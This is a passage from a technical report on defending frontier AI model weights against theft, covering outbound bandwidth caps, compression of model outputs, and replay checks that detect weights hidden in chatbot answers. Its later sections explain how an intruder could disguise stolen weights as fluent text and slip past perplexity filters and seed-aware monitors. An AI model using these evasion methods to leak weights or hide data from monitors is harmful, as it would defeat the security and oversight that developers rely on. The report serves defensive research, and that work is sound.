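| OpenAI | June 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes, in its research environment | None |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Not mentioned, though RAND's SL4 benchmark includes one | Not mentioned | None |
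| Meta | February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

The table compares published statements, and a developer may use a cap without announcing it. The other four companies' documents predate the security incidents of summer 2026, and those companies may have tightened their rules since.

### The dispute over copies in cloud data centres

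Google, Amazon and Microsoft also host Anthropic's models. In February 2026, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both required ASL-3 protection, through all three companies' cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. Serving a model from a cloud company's data centre requires a working copy of the weights there.

In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude too, a critic argued in a forum post that the company was probably violating its own policy. The argument had four steps:

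1. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at cloud companies.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive approved the theft, an espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines, for instance by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

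The critic saw only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider a theft worth the risk within a year. But he objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, and that those attackers' reluctance to attack does not make its defences stronger.

A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where its models ran, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee instead said that the May 2025 change to the insider wording had put this kind of theft outside the standard.

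The critic thought that few readers would take "insiders" to include a cloud company's staff. The policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. He estimated that, read broadly, this might include two or three thousand people, though he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The second employee then explained that by "insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, but was unsure why the policy was worded as it was. On his reading, the policy covers attacks by a cloud worker who can reach the machines but has no such authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls.

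If cloud staff with access to the machines count as insiders, Anthropic has kept to its policy, but the policy doesn't cover some of the people best placed to steal the weights. If they don't, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from them, and whether it meets the standard depends on what someone with physical access can do.

Participants also disagreed about that. One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that no Amazon employee can log in and read a customer's data, and which an outside security firm had reviewed. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what servers would need to resist physical tampering, and inferred that existing data centres fell short. The Nitro design is good evidence that an ordinary administrator can't misuse an account,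 but much weaker evidence that the servers would resist a team that can open the machine. Nobody in the exchange presented a test of the servers that hold Claude.

The second employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report still covers corporate espionage and defines sophisticated insiders by access to systems that process weights, so the ambiguity remains.

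### What a cap can do when another company runs the building

Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its 2025 report lists examples including multi-factor authentication, separation between systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. A bandwidth limit is not among them, although the list may not be complete.

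In a rented data centre, Anthropic can limit traffic leaving its own part of the network, which would slow an outsider who breaks into its servers or an Anthropic employee who misuses them. But the cloud company controls the physical machines and switches, so one of its employees who managed to copy a server's memory or remove a disk would not need to use the capped connection.

Dividing control also has an advantage. If the cloud company enforces the cap on equipment that Anthropic's staff cannot reconfigure, a thief who has taken over Anthropic's systems cannot raise it without also compromising the cloud company. For this to work, the cloud company would need to agree to a fixed limit and to report any change.

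Measuring the traffic would be harder than in Greenblatt's design, where a single cable leaves a dedicated building. A cloud data centre serves many customers over shared connections, so the cap has to cover all traffic leaving the racks that hold the weights, including traffic on the connections the provider uses to manage the machines.

Storing the weights at many sites adds to the problem, because the limits at separate sites add up as those on separate servers do. An intruder who controlled a management system common to all the sites could take a different piece of the file from each. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that the number of places to attack grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

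## Compressing model outputs to fit under a lower cap

A cap has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for, so a developer who wants a lower cap has to make those answers smaller. Greenblatt's upload budget relied on shrinking them to 0.1 bits per token. In April 2026 researchers compressed real chat logs to about 1.5 bits per token, which is roughly a tenth of the uncompressed size but 15 times Greenblatt's figure. They also tested methods that send far less data but change what the customer receives.

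### Arithmetic coding with a shared weak model

In Greenblatt's design, the same weak model runs in the inner and the outer data centre, and both copies see the customer's question. Arithmetic coding uses the weak model's predictions to encode the whole answer as a single number between 0 and 1. The lower the probability the weak model assigns to the answer, the more digits the number needs.

Suppose a customer asks for the capital of Australia, and the strong model answers "It is Canberra." in four tokens. For each token in order, the weak model divides the current range among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the inner site keeps the part that belongs to the actual token.

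| Token | Weak model's probability | Range after this token | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| is | 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 3.32 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.356 | 0.15 |

At the third step the weak model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.1, so Sydney takes the range from 0 to 0.32 and Canberra takes 0.32 to 0.36. Any number in the final range identifies the answer. The inner site sends the binary digits 010101, which stand for 21/64, or about 0.328. The outer site runs its own copy of the weak model on the question, divides the range the same way, finds that 0.328 falls in the part for "It", and repeats the process until it has the full answer. Leaving aside the marker that ends the answer, six bits replace the 64 that four tokens take at two bytes each. Under the weak model, more than two-thirds of the answer's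 information content comes from "Canberra", the one word that the model got wrong.

A token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. According to *Information Capacity* (2025), the length of the actual message is the sum over its tokens, rounded up, plus one bit to avoid ambiguity at the edges of the range, so a sum of 4.8 bits becomes a six-bit message. The extra is negligible for a long answer, but if the inner site sends a separate message for every ten tokens, it could add as many as two bits to about 15. Coding many customers' text as one message avoids most of this.

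### What limits the compression

The average cost per token is the cross-entropy between the two models. If the strong model chooses token k with probability P(k) and the weak model gives it probability Q(k), the expected number of bits is

H(P, Q) = Σ P(k) × log₂(1/Q(k)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term, the entropy, measures how random the strong model's choices are. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed because the weak model's probabilities are wrong. For example, suppose the strong model picks one word nine times in ten and another word once in ten, while the weak model rates them equally likely. Encoding each choice then takes one bit on average, of which 0.47 is entropy and 0.53 is divergence. Even if the weak model's probabilities were exactly right, each choice would still take 0.47 bits on average.

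The random seed in Greenblatt's design might remove the entropy as well. If both sites make their random choices with the same seed, a weak model that matched the strong one perfectly would choose the same tokens, and the inner site would have nothing to send. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thought the amount of data sent might then equal the divergence between the models, though he was not certain which coding scheme would achieve this. He also suggested training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and the strong one to write briefly and depart from the weak model's predictions only where that improves the answer.

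### Fabien Roger's 2024 experiment

Fabien Roger ran the small experiment that Greenblatt reported in the same essay. He used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. He trained a larger model on Alpaca answers, trained a smaller one on the larger model's outputs, and then measured how well the smaller model predicted the larger one's answers to instructions he had not used in training.

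The compressed size was already below one bit per token and fell further as both models grew with the gap between them held fixed, but reaching 0.1 bits still seems unlikely without further measures. Two conditions made compression easier. The larger model always chose its most likely token, which made the entropy zero, and the smaller model had been trained on exactly the kind of text it had to predict, whereas a public service has to handle every topic its customers bring.

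### Compressing real chats without loss

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the method on real conversations. The team overlaps with the one behind the terabyte-a-day estimate, and two of its five members work at Anthropic. They sorted a million logged chatbot conversations from the LMSYS-Chat collection into 50 topics. For ten of these topics, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model to one kind of text. The weak model was Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and the test samples were at least 200 tokens long.

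The compression ratio was calculated against about 15 bits per token, the number needed to pick one token from Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 without any prediction. A repeat of the experiment used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

| Weak model | Ratio on LMSYS-Chat | Ratio on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B without an adapter | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| With an adapter for the wrong topic, on average | 0.13 | 0.14 |
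| With the adapter for the right topic | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| With an adapter that a router chose from the prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |

General-purpose compression programs such as gzip and Brotli managed only 0.36 to 0.49 on a sample of the WildChat messages.

The service isn't told which topic a conversation belongs to, so a router compares the prompt with examples of each topic and picks the closest. On LMSYS-Chat, it picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time from the prompt alone, and 72 percent when it also had the answer. The compressed output took 1.45 bits per token with the prompt alone and 1.37 with the answer included. The difference is small because neighbouring topics share much of their language. The inner site has the answer, so it could use it to choose among the ten adapters and send the choice to the outer site. That takes at most four bits per answer, or 0.02 bits per token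 for a 200-token answer.

Compression also varies by topic. Role-play and fiction compressed to a ratio of 0.05 with an adapter for the topic. Code improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10 with its own adapter, while adapters for other topics left it at 0.20. A coding service would therefore need its own adapter more than most services would.

Rinberg and colleagues concluded that chats are about twice as compressible as Wikipedia text, but they compared chats compressed with adapters to Wikipedia text compressed without them. Without adapters, the two compression ratios are almost the same, at 0.18 and 0.176. Adapters halve the ratio for chats but reduce it only to 0.148 for Wikipedia. The chat result therefore depends on training adapters on text much like the text to be compressed, and a developer would have to keep retraining them as its models and customers change.

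On WildChat, routed compression took 1.53 to 1.55 bits per token, so 1.5 is a fair round figure for the two collections. Both collections are a few years old, and their text comes from weaker models than those a cap would protect. A developer could probably use fewer bits per token with a weak model larger than Mistral 7B, trained on the strong model's own answers. But a stronger model may also write text that is harder for a weak model to predict.

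### Sending a shorter answer

Lossless coding reproduces the strong model's text exactly. Customers usually want a good answer rather than a particular wording, so the inner site could send a different text that takes fewer bits. Rinberg and colleagues tried this on 90 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of three Anthropic models in the study, wrote the solutions, and Mistral 7B compressed them.

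Generating ten solutions and sending the most compressible one lowered the ratio only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.063. Asking Opus to rewrite its solution as briefly as possible lowered it much more, to 0.039 with one attempt and 0.034 with the best of ten. If these ratios were calculated the same way as those for the chats, the rewrites take up between 0.5 and 0.6 bits per token of the original solution.

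The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but about half their size after compression. Phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore" take almost no bits to send because the weak model predicts them easily. Removing them leaves equations and variable names, which take many more bits per character. Telling a model to write less therefore reduces the number of bits by a smaller proportion than the number of words.

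Choosing the most compressible solution did not noticeably reduce accuracy. To check whether the rewrites were still useful, the researchers hid the final answer before the model shortened its solution, then tested whether the model could recover the answer from the short version. They did not test clarity or teaching value, and they acknowledged that a person might find the short version harder to follow.

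### Ten yes-or-no questions

The third method sends ten bits per answer, however long the answer is. Rinberg and colleagues modelled it on the game Twenty Questions. The weak model was Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, and the strong one was Opus. The exchange has four steps:

1. Haiku writes its own answer to the customer's problem.
2. Haiku asks ten yes-or-no questions about its answer, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items.
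3. Opus answers each question with yes or no.
4. Haiku revises its answer in the light of the replies and gives the result to the customer.

Only the ten replies have to leave the inner site. The questions can come from outside, since the cap does not apply to inbound data, or the inner site can generate the same questions with its own copy of Haiku. At ten bits per answer, a thief would need 800 billion answers to send out a terabyte.

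The researchers took the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had failed, and measured what share Haiku solved after the exchange. This recovery rate was 23 to 72 percent on tests they classed as easier and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Haiku might improve just by checking its own work, so they also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers Haiku's questions |
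|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

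Haiku recovered about 107 of the 557 problems alone and about 118 with help from Opus. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain therefore needed no data from the inner site. Opus helped most in geometry, where it added nine points, but Haiku did better without it on AIME. The 72 percent at the top of the range comes from only 12 problems.

Even the small remaining advantage may be overstated. The researchers give conflicting accounts of whether Opus could see the correct answers while it replied, which it could not do in a real service. In a version where Opus used only its own solution and a judging model could end the exchange early, its average advantage over the control fell from 2.7 points to 0.1. When the judge compared Haiku's answer with Opus's solution, the advantage was 1.8 points.

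On AIME, the replies achieve little for their size. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which fits in ten bits. Opus could have sent just that number and given Haiku the right answer to every problem in the comparison, instead of 7 percent of them. The researchers note the same weakness for GPQA, a multiple-choice test where two bits identify the right option.

The transcripts suggest why the questions carry so little information. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question, so Haiku fixed its mistake without being corrected. In another 37 percent, one or two replies exposed a specific misunderstanding, such as a misread phrase in a word problem. The exchange failed when Haiku checked each step of a solution that started from the wrong set-up, or asked about side issues such as a program's format instead of the bug. Asking 100 questions brought small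 and inconsistent gains. When Opus wrote the questions, recovery rose to 52 percent on Python programs and 13 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but a real service would also have to send those questions out.

### Stricter limits for stronger models

Rinberg and colleagues suggested combining these methods in a layered design, with tighter limits on more capable models. The most capable model would send only yes-or-no replies to a weaker gateway model, which would write the full answers under a looser limit. If those answers weren't good enough, the service could fall back on a compressed rewrite, and then on lossless coding of the original answer.

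A judge has to decide when the result falls short, and the judges in the tests did this badly. On algebra, a judging model accepted nearly 99 percent of Haiku's answers early, usually after five questions. On AIME, it gave most answers low scores but could not stop Haiku from abandoning correct ones during the questioning. A lenient judge lets wrong answers through, while a strict one sends most traffic to the fallbacks, which uses up the bits that the questions were meant to save.

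The design also assumes that a more capable model is more dangerous to lose. The researchers acknowledged that if every model above a certain size, including the gateway, needs the strictest limit, the layers may add nothing.

### Greenblatt's estimate at the measured figure

At 0.1 bits per token, Greenblatt's books for everyone on Earth came to a tenth of the size of GPT-6's weights. At 1.5 bits, they take up more space than the weights:

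8 × 10^14 tokens × 1.5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.5 × 10^14 bytes, or 150 terabytes

His later estimate of 200 trillion tokens, based on real traffic, still fits. The comparison is much worse for the two models assumed earlier from Google's 2026 traffic.

| Case | Size of weights | Lifetime output | Output at 1.5 bits per token | Output compared with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's GPT-6, a book for everyone | 100 TB | 800 trillion tokens | 150 TB | 1.5 times |
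| Greenblatt's GPT-6, estimate from traffic | 100 TB | 200 trillion tokens | 38 TB | 0.4 times |
| Assumed flagship of 2026 | 3 TB | 83 trillion tokens | 16 TB | 5 times |
| Assumed cheap model of 2026 | 0.1 TB | 415 trillion tokens | 78 TB | 780 times |

If every answer compressed as well as the mathematics rewrites, to about 0.55 bits per original token, the assumed flagship model would still send out 5.7 terabytes. That is nearly twice the size of its weights and too much for a lifetime budget.

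Compression still helps, because a lower cap makes the weights take longer to steal. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day at two bytes per token would need only about 94 gigabytes at 1.5 bits per token. With the cap at that level, copying a one-terabyte model would take 11 days instead of one if the thief used the whole link, and 107 days if the thief could use only a tenth of it. Compression helps the thief less, because weights are generally harder to shrink than text.

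Compression also makes RAND's example limit for SL4 less restrictive. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would allow about 8,500 tokens per second with output compressed to 1.5 bits per token, compared with about 400 as plain text. That rate could serve a sizeable organisation but not a popular chatbot.

### Extra computing on both sides

In *Waiting to Decompress*, Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues called the speed of compression with language models "painfully low" and complained that recent papers had left out the running time.

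Better software has since reduced the problem. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) reached up to 181 kilobytes per second on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, almost 19 times as fast as earlier code. At that speed, a service that writes 500 billion tokens a day, as in the earlier one-terabyte example, would need about 130 such chips at each site if each token is about four bytes of ordinary text. That is a small expense for a company with that much traffic.

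The actual number could be much higher. The inner site can process a finished answer in one pass, but the outer site normally has to recover the tokens one after another, as if the weak model were writing the answer. The fast system also reduced text only to 0.14 of its original size, whereas 1.5 bits per token is about 0.05 of the size of ordinary text. The two figures come from different text, so they don't show how much the extra speed worsened compression.

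In *HyperZip*, Nguyen, Tran and Phan (2026) tried to speed up decoding with diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once. They found that a model runs faster when it commits to tokens it is less sure of, but it then needs more bits. To recover some of the lost compression, they used a second network to adapt the model to each document. This lowered the compression ratio for programming text from 18.0 to 16.3 percent, while speed stayed near 140 tokens per second. The gains on other kinds of text were half a percentage point or less.

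### Keeping the two copies in step

Arithmetic coding works only if both copies of the weak model calculate exactly the same probabilities. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. If such a difference makes the outer site decode one wrong token, that token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, and the rest of the answer turns into nonsense.

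In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and part of Jane Austen's *Emma* on one Apple laptop, then tried to restore them on another with a different chip. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files were restored correctly.

PMATIC handles mismatches between the sender's and receiver's probabilities by making both machines round to the same value. It encodes each token as a series of yes-or-no choices and divides the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into bins. If the sender's probability for a choice lies safely inside a bin, both machines use the middle of the bin. If it lies so close to an edge that the receiver's might fall on the other side, the sender sets an extra "helper" bit, and both use the edge.

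Every file decompressed correctly when the margin for error was wide enough. But on a standard set of Wikipedia text, that margin more than tripled the compression ratio, from 0.078 to 0.249. A similar increase would raise 1.5 bits per token to nearly 5, losing much of the gain from compression. A narrow margin added only about 9 percent, but the laptops needed the wide one. The method could probably be improved, because helper bits took up about a third of the compressed files at the widest setting, and the coding assumed the sender would need to set them seven times as often as it did.

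A developer that controls both sites can avoid most of this by using the same chips, software and batch sizes on each side, though this reduces speed somewhat. Batch size matters because a server may round differently when it is busy and processes many requests together. Keeping the sites matched means that an upgrade to either requires changing both. Rinberg and colleagues proposed restarting the code every few dozen tokens to limit the build-up of errors, which they estimated would add about an eighth of a bit per token. They did not yet consider this a robust solution.

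The question method has the same weakness if the inner site generates its own copy of the questions, because one different question makes the replies meaningless. The simplest remedy is to send the questions inwards over a one-way link. If that is impossible, the inner site could compress the whole exchange and send it out. In a test on 90 exchanges, each took about 720 bits, even though the weak model was compressing its own text. This is 72 times the ten bits that make the method attractive, though the researchers considered the increase modest.

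### Delay and altered answers

With lossless coding, customers mainly notice the small bursts that Greenblatt expected. The other methods make them wait. A rewrite cannot start until the original answer is complete, and picking the best of ten answers requires generating all ten first. With the question method, Haiku has to write a full answer, ask its questions and write a second answer before the customer can safely rely on anything.

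Altered answers may be a bigger commercial problem. A customer who pays for the strong model receives text that a weaker one wrote or that the strong one cut down, and may not be able to tell. Rinberg and colleagues warned that mistakes from rewriting could build up in later steps of a task, and that choosing answers for their compressibility could work against longer explanations and text in other languages. Rewriting could also break the exact format that software calling the model may need. The researchers tested mathematics, science and code with checkable answers, so their results don't show how the question method would handle essays or advice.

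Compression can also disguise the theft of weights. Arithmetic decoding turns any random-looking string of bits into fluent text, because it picks each token according to the weak model's probabilities. An intruder who controlled the inner site could send encrypted pieces of the weights in place of compressed answers, and customers would see replies about as good as the weak model's. An accomplice posing as a customer could recover the stolen data by running the same weak model on those replies.

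## Checking outputs for weights hidden in ordinary traffic

An intruder can use arithmetic decoding to disguise stolen weights as answers to customers, which a cap on outbound data has to let through. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding data in an innocent-looking message. It suits language models because a sentence can usually continue in several sensible ways, and the intruder can make each choice of continuation stand for some data. How much of the cap the intruder can use this way depends on how well the developer can tell the intruder's choices from the model's.

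### Filters for strange text

A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 could carry about 17 bits of stolen data if the thief didn't care how the answer looked. But the answer would be gibberish, and a simple program that searches for random characters and broken words would find it.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes a better filter, which uses a small language model to measure the perplexity of all outgoing text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it rises with the number of bits needed to compress the text. The check can run after the text is sent, so customers don't wait. The operator can also tolerate many false alarms. If 100 megabytes of flagged text got out each day, a thief who used all of it would need 20,000 days to copy two terabytes.

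A commenter objected that the filter fails against an intruder who controls the whole data centre, because natural text is partly unpredictable and the intruder can use all of that unpredictability to carry stolen data. Real chats compress to about 1.5 bits per token, so the intruder could hide up to roughly that much in each token without making the text look stranger than usual. The theft would take about as long as it would if the answers were compressed and the outbound cap lowered to match. The commenter preferred compression because a physical limit is easier to enforce than a judgement about text. A reply defended the filter for cases where the intruder controls only some of the machines.

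The filter leaves this gap because it compares an answer with language in general. To close most of the gap, the developer has to compare the answer with what this particular model should have written.

### Recomputing an answer from its random seed

In November 2025 a team that overlaps with the one behind the terabyte-a-day estimate published such a check, which it revised in March 2026. The check relies on how a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and a separate step called the sampler chooses one with the help of random numbers. The computer generates those numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same model, request and seed should produce the same answer. The check has five steps:

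1. The server that handles customers' connections logs every request, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the request and the answer together, which gives the model's scores at every position in one pass.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position.
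5. It rates how plausible each token in the answer is, allowing for small rounding errors, and flags the implausible ones for the security team.

In the third step, the verification server reads the answer as the customer received it. If it generated its own answer instead, one different word would change everything after it, and the two texts could no longer be compared.

One common sampler adds a random number to each token's score and chooses the highest total. Suppose three words could come next:

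| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 3.10 | 2.90 | 6.00 |
| big | 2.60 | 3.38 | 5.98 |
| huge | 2.90 | −0.80 | 2.10 |

An honest server sends "large", or occasionally "big" if a rounding error shifts one of the scores slightly. It would almost never send "huge", although the model gives "huge" a higher probability than "big". A perplexity filter would accept all three words because it does not use the random numbers.

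The rating depends on the gap Δ between the highest total and the total of the token that the server sent:

rating = ln Φ(−Δ ÷ (σ√2))

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number falls below x, and σ is the assumed size of the rounding noise. With σ set to 1, "large" gets the maximum rating of −0.69, "big" gets −0.70 and "huge" gets −5.8.

The team then sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if its rating is at or above a threshold, such as −5. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it is still among the model's most likely tokens, such as the top eight before the random numbers are applied, and "dangerous" if it is not. In the example, "huge" is suspicious.

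### How rounding noise sets the usable share

If only one token at a given position would pass as safe, the thief can't hide any data there. If two would pass, the choice between them can carry one bit. The team counts three bits for a suspicious token, equivalent to a choice among eight, and about 16 bits for a dangerous one, which could be anything in the vocabulary. The average over all tokens is an upper limit on how much a thief can hide per token, whatever code the thief uses.

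If computing were perfectly repeatable, this limit would be zero. But honest servers don't always reproduce the same token, because of the rounding differences that also interfere with compression. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced these differences to the type of graphics processor (GPU), the software version and the number of requests the GPU handles at once. They change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, and the 2025 team found that over 98 percent of tokens come out the same.

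Asking the model for unpredictable text doesn't help the thief much either. One of the researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, 99 random numbers and asked it for another, with the sampler set to take the top-scoring token. Ten attempts produced only two different numbers.

The amount of noise depends on where the model runs. The team sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini a thousand times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 5 percent of the points in the map had more than one continuation, compared with only 0.2 percent in the same experiment with Llama 3.1 on their own machines. A busy public service may therefore give a thief many more near-ties to exploit than a quiet laboratory machine.

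### The 0.5 percent result

The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, they reduced the usable share to under 0.5 percent while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens. At that share, a theft takes at least 200 times as long, so a two-day theft would take over a year. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

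Two of the team's figures depend on the unit. In their example of an unprotected theft, weights of "1000Gb" leave in 1.25 days under a limit of 800 gigabytes a day. This is correct if "Gb" means gigabytes, but 1,000 gigabits would leave in under four hours. The false-alarm rate is 0.01 percent, or one honest token in 10,000; a rate of 0.01 would be one in 100.

A later test supports the percentage. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed 250 honest answers, some 52,000 tokens in total, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their alarm rates imply that about four of the answers contained a token in the dangerous class, which is close to one token in 10,000.

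The 0.5 percent is a share of about 16 bits per token, or 0.08 bits. If a service writes 500 billion tokens a day, the thief gets 5 gigabytes a day and needs 200 days to take a terabyte. Compressing the answers doesn't slow this thief further. At 1.5 bits per token, the cap could fall to 94 gigabytes a day, but the thief could still hide 5 gigabytes in the text, about 5 percent of the lower cap. The reductions from compression and verification therefore don't multiply, though a lower cap still restricts a thief who finds a way around the check.

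The amount of data a thief can take each day also grows with the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimated that a thief could still use about 0.1 bits per token after replay checks. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 Mbit/s, or a terabyte in under three days. This implies about 35 trillion output tokens a day, 70 times as many as in the example above. For the very largest services, keeping the usable share small is not enough protection unless the developer also divides the traffic among separately protected sites.

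### What the checking costs

A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, so reading the text takes an estimated one-third to one-tenth as much computing as writing it. But the verification server has to read the request as well as the answer, and requests are often much longer. If a tenth of all tokens are output, rechecking every answer would take 53 to 83 percent as much computing as the original service.

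Checking a random sample takes far less work than checking every answer. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, and the required sample size doesn't depend on how many answers the service sends. For the same chance of including at least 100, the sample must be about 12,500. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues similarly calculated that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching a server that misreports one record in a thousand.

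The 2025 team estimated that an operator needs one verification GPU for every 200,000 GPUs serving customers, and needs to check fewer than one answer in 10,000. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers, so checking one in 10,000 means 50,000 checks a day. If a thief replaced 1 percent of the answers with stolen data, the checks would cover about 500 of those a day. The first would come after about three minutes, when roughly 20 megabytes of stolen data had left.

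This calculation covers only a thief whose answers fail when checked. The 0.5 percent limit is meant for a careful thief, who stays within the tolerance for rounding noise and passes every check, however many answers the operator samples.

False alarms are a bigger problem than computing. If the check wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000, checking all 500 billion tokens would produce 50 million false flags a day. Checking only the one-in-10,000 sample reduces that to about 5,000, spread over nearly a tenth of the sampled answers. No security team could investigate each one, so the operator has to decide how many flags, from which customer or machine and over what period, should count as an attack. The team didn't set this threshold because a thief might spread the data over many customers or concentrate it on one GPU.

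After an alarm, the operator can slow the customer's traffic, take the server offline or regenerate the answer. Holding every answer until it passes the check would prevent a leak instead of just revealing it, but it would delay customers and require checking all the traffic.

The checks also have a commercial use, which may give developers a reason to pay for them before they worry about theft. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, uses the check to test whether a provider ran the model it claimed to run, at the stated numerical precision and settings. In the paper's experiments, the method detected simulated software bugs.

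### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2025 scheme, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. They used four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On every model, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of runs of 250 honest answers. It also missed every theft by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The intruder chose only words that the model rated highly, like "huge" in the example, so the tokens counted as suspicious but never as dangerous.

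On Qwen3-30B, the model behind the 0.5 percent figure, this thief hid an estimated 0.12 bits per token, 50 percent more than the 0.08 that the figure allows. The original limit depends on suspicious tokens making up less than 0.5 percent of the total, so it doesn't protect an operator who ignores them.

The alternative method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor checks for a mismatch that was not a near-tie. The score rises if such mismatches are more frequent than in honest traffic and falls or stays level if they are not. The operator raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the score does not rise on average, so a theorem from 1939 limits the chance of its ever reaching 200 to one in 200. With another 0.5 percent allowed for errors in measuring the honest rate, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent however long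 the monitoring lasts.

The tests covered an intruder who didn't know the seed and one who did. An intruder who knows the seed can see which tokens are nearly tied and change only those, where an honest server might also have differed. The table gives the fastest of the three leaks tested for an intruder who knows the seed.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Answers before the alarm, thief without the seed | Bits hidden per token, thief with the seed | Runs of 250 answers in which the alarm caught the thief with the seed |
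|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms. It caught the thief without the seed every time, but caught the thief with the seed only on the two less noisy models. Even on those models, it missed some slower leaks by the thief with the seed. On Llama, it detected a leak of 0.018 bits per token in 46 percent of runs and never detected one of 0.007 bits per token. The two noisier models are both mixtures of experts, but the researchers warned that four models are too few to attribute the noise to that design. Noise also did not rise consistently with model size.

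An undetected leak of 0.046 bits per token would carry 2.9 gigabytes a day out of the example service, so a terabyte would take about eleven months. But the test covers only the beginning of such a theft, since the undetected thief on OLMoE hid less than 500 bytes in 250 answers.

Longer monitoring might catch the theft if the operator first measured honest traffic more precisely. The researchers measured only 125 honest answers per model. With so few, the method has to assume that a kind of mismatch that never appeared among them could still occur in up to 5.6 percent of honest answers, which leaves the thief plenty of room to hide data. A large service could measure millions of answers and lower that limit.

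The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of prompts, the hardware or the software changes, and the operator then has to measure again. An accomplice who chooses unusual prompts can also invalidate it. The operator has to take the first measurements while the server is uncompromised, which is hard to confirm if intruders can hide for years.

### Removing the noise

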